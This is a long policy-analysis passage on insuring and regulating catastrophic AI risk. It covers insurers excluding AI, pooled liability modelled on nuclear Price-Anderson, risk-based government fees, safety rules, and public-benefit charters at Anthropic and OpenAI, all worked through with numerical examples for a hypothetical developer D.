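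Insurers have been moving away from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers asked state regulators in 2026 to let them exclude AI from their policies. Regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to reject any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a hospital's insurer could refuse to pay an injured patient who merely alleged that the hospital had used D's model.

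These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. The largest disasters were probably uninsured already. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts and from failures of critical infrastructure, which would include D's regional blackout.

Allen thinks insurers are behaving rationally. Insurance works best when claims are independent, so that premiums from the many customers who have no accident pay for the few who do. But a fault in one popular AI model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. The size of a typical claim is also hard to predict. Losses over AI falsehoods, fraud and copyright lawsuits have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada lost over its chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. A company that buys insurance also knows far more about how it uses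 AI than its insurer does.

A few specialist insurers do offer AI cover, but Allen reports that they cap it at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. If D had that much above its own $100 billion, it would recover less than 0.1% of the missing tail at an index of 1. EconoFact, a website on economic policy, reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Like a captive, that would add nothing to E, because the money already belongs to the company.

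Allen's main worry is that businesses without insurance will avoid AI, and the paper recommends government support to help them adopt it faster. Trout's aim is different. Cheap insurance for every business that uses D's model would compensate more victims of ordinary accidents, but it would also encourage wider use of the model and wouldn't necessarily make D safer.

Anthropic described the gap in its own insurance in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for selling shares to the public, dated October 26. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as telling investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" that AI incidents could cause. Anthropic adds that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or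 expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect against investor lawsuits, so these statements don't show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely. But the warning about the industry's capacity matches Trout's estimate, and it comes from a company that has tried to buy insurance. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for the copyright settlement. The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other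 parties' losses without limit, but in a catastrophe Anthropic could pay no more than it had left.

The shortage of cover is a serious problem for a mandate. If a law required D to hold $20 billion of catastrophe insurance but D could buy at most $300 million, D would have to stop operating. The mandate would then amount to a ban, which some people might welcome. A law meant to keep D in business and make it safer would also have to create the mutual, or another insurer, to sell D the cover.

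## The case for pooled liability, state cover and direct safety rules

Insurers could add about $20 billion to what D can pay, a small fraction of the $5 trillion in damage from an epidemic. D's rivals together have more money than insurers could add, and the government has more still. If a safety rule prevented the epidemic, there would be no victims to compensate.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other leading AI developers would pay whatever the responsible developer could not. The idea comes from US state guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay claims against an insurer that has failed.

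Suppose D has four rivals with $100 billion each. If D caused a $300 billion accident, it would pay the first $100 billion, and the rivals would share the other $200 billion in proportion to how risky each was. A formula would estimate each rival's risk from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, uses similar formulas to set what it charges banks.

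Together the five companies could pay $500 billion. The pool would therefore cover the part of D's missing tail between $100 billion and $500 billion:

- With a tail index of 1, the expected loss in that range is 0.05 × ln(500/100) = 0.08, or $80 million a year. This is 35% of the $230 million missing tail.
- With an index of 0.5, it is 0.1 × (√500 − √100) = 1.24, or $1.24 billion a year. This is 14% of the $9 billion missing tail.

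These figures optimistically assume that each rival still has $100 billion after D's accident. Customers and investors might abandon the whole industry, and the government might order every developer to stop. The rivals would also have to sell similar chips and data centres at the same time, probably at low prices. If the disaster halved what each rival could pay, the pool would shrink to $300 billion. It would then recover 24% of the missing tail at an index of 1 and 8% at 0.5.

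### Watching each other

If rivals pay only after D has lost everything, D's own incentives stay the same, and D still wouldn't spend money on screening its users. Any improvement has to come from the rivals, who now have a reason to care how D behaves.

Friedman expects developers to respond by negotiating safety agreements, sharing tools for controlling AI and accepting outside audits. They might also insure each other, as many of the largest US law firms do. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a challenge under competition law, but suggests that the statute exempt them to remove any doubt.

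Suppose the five developers consider an agreement to screen all their users. Screening would cost each developer $2 billion a year and reduce the annual chance that any of them causes the epidemic from 1% to 0.5%. Under pooled liability, an epidemic would bankrupt all five, because the four rivals would owe the $4.9 trillion that the responsible company couldn't pay. If each developer had only its $100 billion of assets to lose, the agreement would reduce its expected losses by $0.5 billion a year, and none would sign. If each were worth $1 trillion to its shareholders, the reduction would be $5 billion a year, and all five should sign.

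Even without shared liability, D would have reason to sign if an epidemic caused by a rival halved D's value, as in the mutual insurer example. Shared liability matters more if D would otherwise escape most of the damage from a rival's accident.

The nuclear industry provides some evidence that companies can police each other. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes a case in which the industry's inspection institute took its warnings to a utility's board and the government regulator after the utility didn't act on them. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But US utilities mostly had local monopolies at the time, so they risked little by showing each other their plants. D would be much less willing to show its unreleased models to competitors, who could also use safety complaints to delay its products.

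Friedman's formula might not reward D for being careful, either. Computing power and revenue measure D's size, and neither would change if D screened its users. Even a perfect measure of riskiness would fail to reward care in the largest disasters. If a rival caused the epidemic, D would owe $1.2 trillion if the other four firms were equally risky, or $700 billion if D were half as risky as the other three, and either amount would bankrupt it.

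### Does pooling make developers careless?

The obvious objection is moral hazard, since D might take less care if its rivals had to pay for part of the harm. Friedman's main answer is to make D use up its own money first, much like paying the deductible on an insurance policy.

Friedman isn't sure this is the best trigger. D might be close to an important safety discovery when it failed, or its staff and models might end up with a less scrupulous owner. The law could instead make rivals contribute once damages passed a fixed sum or a certain share of what D could pay, or let an official decide.

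If an earlier trigger made rivals pay everything above $50 billion, D would pay only $50 billion of an $80 billion accident, even though it could have paid for all of it. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' $30 billion as a loan to D, and denying D government grants and some legal protections.

Friedman also points out that moral hazard exists already, because D can take risks at its victims' expense. Shared liability would shift some of those costs to companies that understand the technology, and they would press D harder the more reckless they thought it was. This is a good defence of the scheme if D must lose everything before the other companies pay, because D's incentives get no worse. The defence is weaker if they start paying sooner, since D would then have less reason to prevent accidents that it now pays for itself. As Friedman acknowledges, either version does little if courts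 rarely hold developers liable.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The US nuclear industry already pools its liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues write in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and reassure private companies that feared enormous claims. The government originally promised to cover some of the losses from large reactors, but phased this out as the industry took on more of the risk.

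Reactor owners must accept all liability for harm to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what the industry can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these amounts for an accident at one large reactor:

| Who pays | How much |
|---|---|
| The site's private insurers | $500 million |
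| The owners of all 95 covered reactors, at about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | About $0.8 billion |
| Congress, if it chooses to | No fixed amount |

The industry's liability therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims might wait over six years for all of the pool's money.

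The scheme worked well after Three Mile Island. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later settled a lawsuit over local economic losses. But the accident cost insurers only about $71 million. No US accident has required money from the pool, so nobody knows how well the pool would work in a disaster.

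*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI, with the government covering losses too large for insurers and the industry. It also notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, which is to be expected when there has been no catastrophe. People harmed by AI would need a firmer promise than the act makes for large reactors. Congress has promised only to decide whether further help is needed, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

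Price-Anderson also differs from Friedman's proposal because the company that caused the accident contributes no more per reactor to the pool than any other company. In a $16.3 billion accident, the owner of a single reactor would contribute about $166 million, or 1% of the total, although it would also lose the reactor. If five AI developers shared losses equally, D would pay only $16 billion of an $80 billion accident. Copying this feature would weaken D's incentive to prevent accidents that ordinary liability handles well.

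### Whether the nuclear cap is a subsidy

Critics say the cap subsidises nuclear power by letting the industry avoid the cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers.

The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (2002), considers it beyond dispute that a subsidy exists. Benjamin Zycher had argued that there was no actual subsidy because no accident had exceeded the limit. Heyes replies that if the government paid for your car insurance, you would be better off whether or not you crashed.

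The size of the subsidy is much less clear. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) extrapolated from the premiums that insurers charged for smaller losses. It estimated a subsidy of $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the limit in 1988. Heyes co-wrote a correction that cut these estimates roughly tenfold, but trusts neither version because both assume that insurers know the true risk of a nuclear disaster. Heyes thinks everyone is equally ignorant of it.

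In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used government safety studies instead and estimated about $600,000 a year per reactor. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, charging for it would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by only about 1%. But the published calculation is hard to follow, because its main example, a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, would average only $15,000 a year.

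*Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that there had been "no direct subsidy". It adds that the pool protects the public better than ordinary liability would. This is compatible with Heyes's view, because victims of an accident at a small utility might collect far more from the pool than the utility could have paid, while the utility itself pays less.

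A subsidy that is small on average can still leave much of the damage from a disaster uncovered. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The US liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Earth Track, a critic of the cap, uses the official estimate of clean-up costs to put Japan's liabilities at more than 15 times the US pool for a single accident. It also warns that the pool shrinks as reactors close.

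The low estimates for nuclear power depend on disasters being extremely rare, and they can't be applied to AI. If a $5 trillion epidemic had a 0.2% chance of happening each year, capping D's liability at $100 billion would excuse it from liability for $9.8 billion of expected harm a year. D couldn't have paid that money anyway, so victims would lose nothing from the cap unless D grew richer.

### Trout's case for copying the nuclear scheme

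*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that AI developers should have strict, exclusive and limited liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Exclusive liability means victims could sue only the developer, not, for example, a hospital that used its model. This would reduce litigation and stop insurers from paying for the same disaster under many policies.

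Trout argues for a legal limit on liability by first noting that D's liability is already limited to what D can pay. A law could set a limit well above that amount and make D insure the difference, so that D would be responsible for more than it is now. Trout expects premiums to be unaffordable without a limit, and thinks a limit much above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful.

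That last claim is doubtful, because the screening would pay for itself if D had $2 trillion at stake. Doing less business might also be the right response. D's new product shouldn't exist, because it earns $1 billion a year and causes $5 billion a year of expected harm.

A $200 billion limit would also need funding. If D had $100 billion and insurers offered another $20 billion, $80 billion would be left unfunded, which D's rivals could cover through a pool like the nuclear industry's. The scheme would then recover 15% of the missing tail at an index of 1 and 5% at an index of 0.5. That is less than Friedman's pool would recover, because the rivals would not have to pay for losses above the limit.

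### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already insure the public against AI catastrophes in a loose sense, because they would be under great pressure to help victims and might rescue a developer that the economy depended on. They usually charge companies nothing for this, so companies have less reason to avoid disasters.

In a second 2024 paper, Trout proposes requiring any developer that trains a model above a certain level of computing power to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee based on the risk. The fee would work as a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it imposes on others. If D's fee equalled the part of the epidemic's expected cost that D couldn't pay, it would be $9.8 billion a year.

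| D's choice | Change in D's yearly fee | Change in D's own expected loss | Other cost or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen users | Falls by $4.9 billion | Falls by $0.1 billion | Costs $2 billion |
| Build the early-warning system | Falls by $8 billion | No change | Cost of the system |
| Launch the new product | Rises by $4.9 billion | Rises by $0.1 billion | Earns $1 billion |

D would now screen its users, pay up to $8 billion a year for early warning, and abandon the product. Punitive damages could have similar effects, but only if a smaller accident revealed the danger first.

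The fee would work even if the government could never pay out, because its purpose is to change what developers do beforehand. Trout notes that governments can't compensate anyone for human extinction, any more than companies can. Charging in advance also avoids awards that exceed what D has. If a model carried a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, the fee would be about $8 trillion, and D couldn't train the model because it couldn't pay.

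### Setting the fee

The government would have to know how large the risk was. Trout would ask experts, including the developers, to estimate it and reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say. They earn a bonus if their answer is more common than people predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is above 0.1%. On average, respondents predict that 30% will say yes, but 45% do, so everyone who said yes gets a bonus. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it think it is, so they can expect their honest answer to be more common than the average prediction. Answering honestly is the best strategy if most other respondents do too.

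D has a strong reason to understate its risk. If the government averaged 100 answers and D said zero instead of 0.2%, D's fee would fall by $98 million a year. The government could offer a bonus for honesty that exceeds this saving, or ignore D's answer when setting D's fee. D's rivals might then exaggerate D's risk to raise its costs. Trout would make sure most respondents were independent, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers.

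These rules encourage experts to answer honestly, but honest experts can still be wrong. Heyes's complaint about nuclear premiums applies here too, because a survey can't reveal what nobody knows. If the experts thought the epidemic was a tenth as likely as it really was, the fee would be too low to make D pay for screening.

The fee also has to reward developers for reducing risk. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees because they rose only with a plant's maximum power output and so didn't reward operators for running it safely. Yet Trout suggests basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. That would discourage large models, although screening its users would do little to lower D's fee unless the government also estimated each developer's risk. Trout mentions individual fees but doesn't explain in detail how to set them.

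Governments have a mixed record with this kind of insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the US flood insurance programme has struggled to set prices. The US terrorism insurance programme charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. There is evidence that it has reduced insurers' care more than similar schemes in other rich countries have.

### Using the fees for safety research

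Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, which developers underfund because rivals can copy it. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and each developer would choose which to fund. The government would then add money under a formula called quadratic financing, which sets each project's total budget by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum.

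If five developers each gave $10 million to a project, its budget would be (5 × √10)² = 250, or $250 million. The developers would supply $50 million and the government $200 million. If D alone gave $50 million, the budget would be (√50)² = 50, or $50 million, and the government would add nothing.

The formula favours research that many developers want. When five contribute equally, an extra dollar from D adds about $5 to the budget, which makes up for D getting only a fifth of the benefit. The fees would give developers a much stronger reason to contribute. Research that halved the risk of an epidemic would save D $4.9 billion a year in fees, whereas without the fees it would save only $0.1 billion. Companies could cheat by splitting one contribution into several or by funding each other's weak projects, so the programme would need to watch for both.

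### Safety rules

A government could also require D to screen its users. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared such rules with liability. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their risks, and it is often cheaper because courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Rules work better when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape being sued. Rules suit the epidemic well because D could pay only 2% of the cost and victims might struggle to trace the attack to its model.

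Rules work because the penalty for breaking one doesn't have to be as large as the harm. D would gain $1.9 billion a year by refusing to screen its users. A fine slightly above that would deter it if inspectors always caught it. If they caught it half the time, the fine would have to exceed $3.8 billion. D could easily pay either fine, so the threat would be credible.

The United States uses direct penalties for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The government pays for any harm they do to the public, up to $16.6 billion. In exchange, it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and employees who knowingly and willfully break those rules can face criminal penalties.

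### A public tolerance curve

Rules can also limit risk without specifying how a company should reduce it. Since D's own curve stops at E, a public body could use society's losses to draw the tolerance curve beyond that point. If it allowed a 0.01% yearly chance of harm above $1 trillion, D's risk would be 16 times the limit at a tail index of 0.5. The public body could then stop D from releasing new models until D had reduced the risk, but let D choose the cheapest way to do so.

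Governments already set related numerical limits for insurers. The European Union's Solvency II rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all reasonably foreseeable risks over a year with 99.5% confidence, which allows at most a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing more than they can pay.

This would be a poor rule for D. With a tail index of 0.5, D has exactly a 0.5% yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion, so it would just pass, although 90% of the expected harm would fall on other people. Solvency II limits how often an insurer can fail, but not how much harm its failure can do. This matters less for insurers because their policies usually limit what they owe. An AI regulator would need separate limits for losses of $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

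### The case against relying on regulators

Friedman doubts that governments can keep up with AI. Developers have more expertise and money than regulators, and writing a rule takes time. A law that required audits only for models above a certain size could soon miss smaller models that had become just as dangerous. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, add that many developers disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for outsiders to check their claims.

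Heyes is also sceptical of regulators and points out that a liability cap makes everyone depend on them more. In a Canadian court case about a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the utility Ontario Hydro still had discretion over safety under regulation. He cited an internal memo in which the utility considered the cost of improvements and looked for alternatives to spending more.

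These are good reasons not to rely on detailed rules alone. If D's engineers knew how to get the same protection as the $2 billion screening for $500 million, a rule requiring the screening would waste $1.5 billion a year. A fee or a limit on risk would let D choose the cheaper method. But courts, insurers and rivals also need information that developers may prefer to keep secret, and the law can at least give a regulator the power to demand it, as Ramakrishnan recommends.

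Shavell thought governments could combine liability with regulation. D could remain liable for accidents it can afford, where it has the knowledge and incentive to take care, and follow public rules for larger ones. The hardest part would be checking whether D met a limit such as a 0.01% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. A company with 16 times that risk would still cause such a disaster only about once in 630 years, so regulators would have to judge D by its models and safeguards rather than its accident record.

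## The case for public-benefit charters

D's directors can find out more about its models than a regulator, because they can ask the people who built them. If they also cared about harm that D could never pay for, they might approve the screening without a rule or a fee. One way to encourage that concern is to make D a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

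A public-benefit charter adds no money, so E would still be $100 billion. If the charter works, it works by changing which losses the directors take into account.

### How much weight is enough

Let w be the weight that D's directors give to a dollar of loss beyond E, compared with a dollar of D's own loss. If w is 0, they ignore losses beyond E, which fall on other people, and if w is 1, they count those losses as fully as D's own.

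The screening costs $2 billion a year. It saves D $0.1 billion a year and saves everyone else 0.1% of the other $4.9 trillion, or $4.9 billion. In billions of dollars, the directors will approve it if:

0.1 + 4.9w ≥ 2, so w ≥ 1.9 / 4.9 ≈ 0.39

They have to treat a dollar lost by a stranger as at least as bad as 39 cents lost by D. Other decisions need different weights.

| Decision | Weight needed |
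|---|---|
| Refuse the new product that earns $1 billion a year | 0.18 |
| Pay for the screening | 0.39 |
| Pay for the screening if it also shifts $1 billion a year of profit to a rival | 0.59 |
| Pay for the screening if it also shifts $4 billion a year of profit to a rival | 1.20 |

The early-warning system saves D nothing and saves other people $8 billion a year, so the directors value it at $8 billion times w a year. If the weight w is 0.39, they would pay up to $3.1 billion a year for it.

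Unlike D's own stake, a weight on strangers' losses gives directors more reason to prevent a disaster the larger it is. If the epidemic would cost $50 trillion instead of $5 trillion, a weight of only 0.04 would justify the screening. Directors who cared even slightly about strangers would therefore take the worst accidents seriously, provided they believed the risk was real. If they thought the $5 trillion epidemic was a tenth as likely as it was, no weight up to 1 would justify the screening.

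The last row of the table shows how the race affects a well-meaning board. A weight above 1 means that even directors who counted the harm in full would refuse to screen alone, unless they valued a rival's profits as much as their own.

The directors would have to count benefits to outsiders too. If the new product were worth more than $4.9 billion a year to people who didn't pay for it, a public-benefit board would be keener to launch it than an ordinary board. Launching may be the right decision, but counting these benefits gives optimistic directors another reason to go ahead.

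### What Delaware law requires

Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, has offered this kind of charter since 2013. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't set the weights, so a board could choose a w of 0.01 or 1.

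Only shareholders can enforce the duty. Directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because the company's conduct affects them. The hospital's patients could still sue D for their injuries, but not its directors for failing to consider their interests.

Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. If it is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. If D were worth $1 trillion, the plaintiffs would need $20 billion of shares while it was private but only $2 million after it listed.

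The directors also have strong protection. They satisfy their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest. A founder with 10% of D, who would lose $190 million a year from the screening, could therefore vote against it and normally still count as disinterested. Failing to balance the three interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict or the charter says otherwise. This makes it easier for a company to shield directors from damages.

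At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of how well it has promoted its public benefit. It doesn't have to publish the statement or have a third party check it, unless its charter or bylaws require that.

### Permission without obligation

Supporters value the charter mainly for the legal protection it gives directors. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider outsiders only to the extent that doing so benefits shareholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC* (2026), a law firm's note on a recent case. The screening costs D's shareholders $1.9 billion a year on average. An ordinary board could justify the screening as an investment in D's reputation but would be unwise to admit sacrificing profit to protect outsiders, which a public-benefit board could do openly.

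The MPower case produced the first written ruling on what directors of public-benefit companies owe shareholders when control changes hands. MPower, which finances international students, urgently needed cash. Two lenders that already owned about a quarter of its shares offered a rescue loan. They could convert the loan into more shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round, which would have raised their stake to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who approved the deal, arguing that the directors hadn't looked hard enough for a better one.

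Directors of an ordinary company that is selling control have to seek the best price reasonably available. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit and held that this rule doesn't apply to a public benefit corporation. D's directors could therefore turn down the highest bidder if they thought that bidder would be reckless with D's models.

Critics can point to the same ruling, because it protects directors whichever way they decide. Suppose D's directors study the epidemic carefully and choose a weight of 0.05. The screening is then worth about $0.35 billion a year to them, and they reject it. They were informed, they had no conflict, and many sensible people have made similar decisions. A court would probably let the decision stand, as it would have if they had approved the screening.

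The charter's legal protection for directors may also add less than supporters think. According to Cooley, Delaware courts have long declined to second-guess well-informed, disinterested directors. Few boards of ordinary corporations would lose a lawsuit for buying a safeguard if they gave a plausible business reason.

The charter is more effective at making directors investigate. MPower's shareholders lost partly because they complained only about the price and never alleged that the directors had ignored the company's public purpose. Cooley warns boards that minutes covering only financial questions leave them exposed. If D's directors had never asked how likely an epidemic was, a shareholder with $2 million of shares would have a better case than MPower's investors did. Unlike ordinary liability, this duty gives directors a reason to look for dangers, though they could still decide not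 to act on them.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Who chooses the directors matters a great deal if the law lets directors choose the weight. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's main addition to the standard form. The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company tried to insulate them from any financial interest in it so that they could balance the public's interests against the shareholders'. Trustees who own no shares lose nothing when a safeguard costs shareholders $1.9 billion a year.

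Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus confirms the main features. The trust's special stock, Class T, pays nothing but lets the trust elect a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly control another special share, Class F, which also pays nothing and carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

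| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust | For one of the four, the board's nominating committee and then the employees |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders | Nobody, while most founders agree |
| Most other shareholder votes | The founders | Nobody, while most founders agree |
| Running the company | Executives | A majority of the board |

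The exception in the first row matters because the trust's four seats out of seven give it a majority of only one. The exception applies to one "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. When the trust picks that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If employees sided with the committee, the trust could count on only three seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

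The trust has also left one of its seats empty. In early October the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors could therefore have lost a vote on a model's release even if all three voted the same way.

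It is less clear who would take such a vote. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust therefore seems to exercise its power through the directors it appoints. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

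Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow the development of the most advanced AI on its own, and that it wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry. A board that cared little about outsiders would take that position. So might a board that counted outsiders' losses in full but expected to lose $4 billion a year to a rival, as in the last row of the table of weights.

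Mowshowitz also thinks that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They could hire specialist advisers, but would first have to recognise when Anthropic's own staff might be wrong.

### OpenAI's foundation and xAI's exit

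OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and left a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper, this power is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, because the committee can act without first replacing any directors.

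However, the foundation has money at stake because it owns 26% of the business. A foundation with 26% of D would bear about $490 million a year of the screening's net cost, money it could otherwise spend on charity. Many of its directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals but says it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, which should help.

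Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees. The committee's power will therefore depend on how much it knows and how willing it is to confront him.

A company can also give up its public-benefit status. Musk's xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and reportedly dropped the status the following year. Delaware made leaving easier in 2020, when it abolished the requirement for supermajority shareholder approval. If D's charter had no further protection, shareholders could turn D back into an ordinary company as soon as the directors' concern for outsiders became expensive. Anthropic's structure is harder to undo because changes need the agreement of several groups.

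### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in 2026, and they began trading on November 19. Before then, shareholders needed 2% of the company to sue over the balancing duty, or about $30 billion of shares at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. Now they need only about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million at that price. A campaign group with a rich donor could afford that, and so could an investor who thought Anthropic spent too much on safety. Either would still have to overcome the directors' legal protection.

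Public shareholders can't outvote the founders because ordinary shares carry at most 49.9% of the votes, however many exist. Lichtenberg reports that partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares. This structure stops investors from replacing directors who refuse profitable risks, but it also stops diversified investors from forcing the company to be more careful in order to protect their shares in other companies.

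The founders have mixed incentives. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If a founder with 10% of D gave away 80% of that stake, the net cost of the screening to that founder would fall from $190 million a year to $38 million, though the founder might still mind the loss to the charities. The founder could still vote as before, because the special share doesn't shrink when founders give away their other shares.

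Investors can pressure a company even if they have no votes. If they sell, the share price falls, staff who hold shares become poorer, and raising more money gets harder. That matters to a company that has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. Anthropic's directors may legally accept a lower share price, but the charter doesn't oblige anyone to keep funding the company.

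When the founders' special share lapses, the trust will still choose most of the board. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the whole board through elections would take several years. The founders' successors on the trust and the board may care much less about losses beyond the point of insolvency, and the charter will let them, like the founders, decide how much weight to give those losses.

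### Has a charter changed a costly decision?

Anthropic has made at least one decision that cost it business. In early 2026 it refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan recounts that President Trump then announced an order for federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to the prospectus, customers may delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute. Anthropic probably also lost some sales by limiting access to its Mythos model.

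These decisions show that Anthropic's leaders will give up some revenue, but not that the charter made them do it. The same founders might have acted the same way at an ordinary company. Shareholders' interests alone could also justify holding back a model that is good at hacking, since Anthropic might have to pay for much of the damage if criminals used it.

OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is the best-known test of a board with a duty to put a mission above profit. The non-profit's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but staff and investors forced them to take him back. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, led to the dismissal. The episode doesn't show whether directors would stop a dangerous model, but it suggests that they would struggle to enforce the decision if employees opposed it. Anthropic has given employees a formal vote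 on one of the trust's directors, which could help either the founders or the trust, depending on what the staff want.

MPower's directors accepted a deal that was bad for existing shareholders, but the company was running out of cash. There is no sign that they did it to protect the public.

Better evidence would be a record of a board rejecting a profitable product because it might harm outsiders, with an estimate of the forgone profit. A natural place for this record would be the statement that public benefit corporations send their shareholders every two years.

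## Where ability to pay ends and catastrophe begins

Directors who want to give weight to losses beyond E first have to know where E is. In the judgment-proof argument, a company's loss curve stops at E, an amount that depends on the company's finances. Lawmakers or economists decide where catastrophe starts, so the two thresholds would match only by coincidence.

### What Anthropic is worth and what it has

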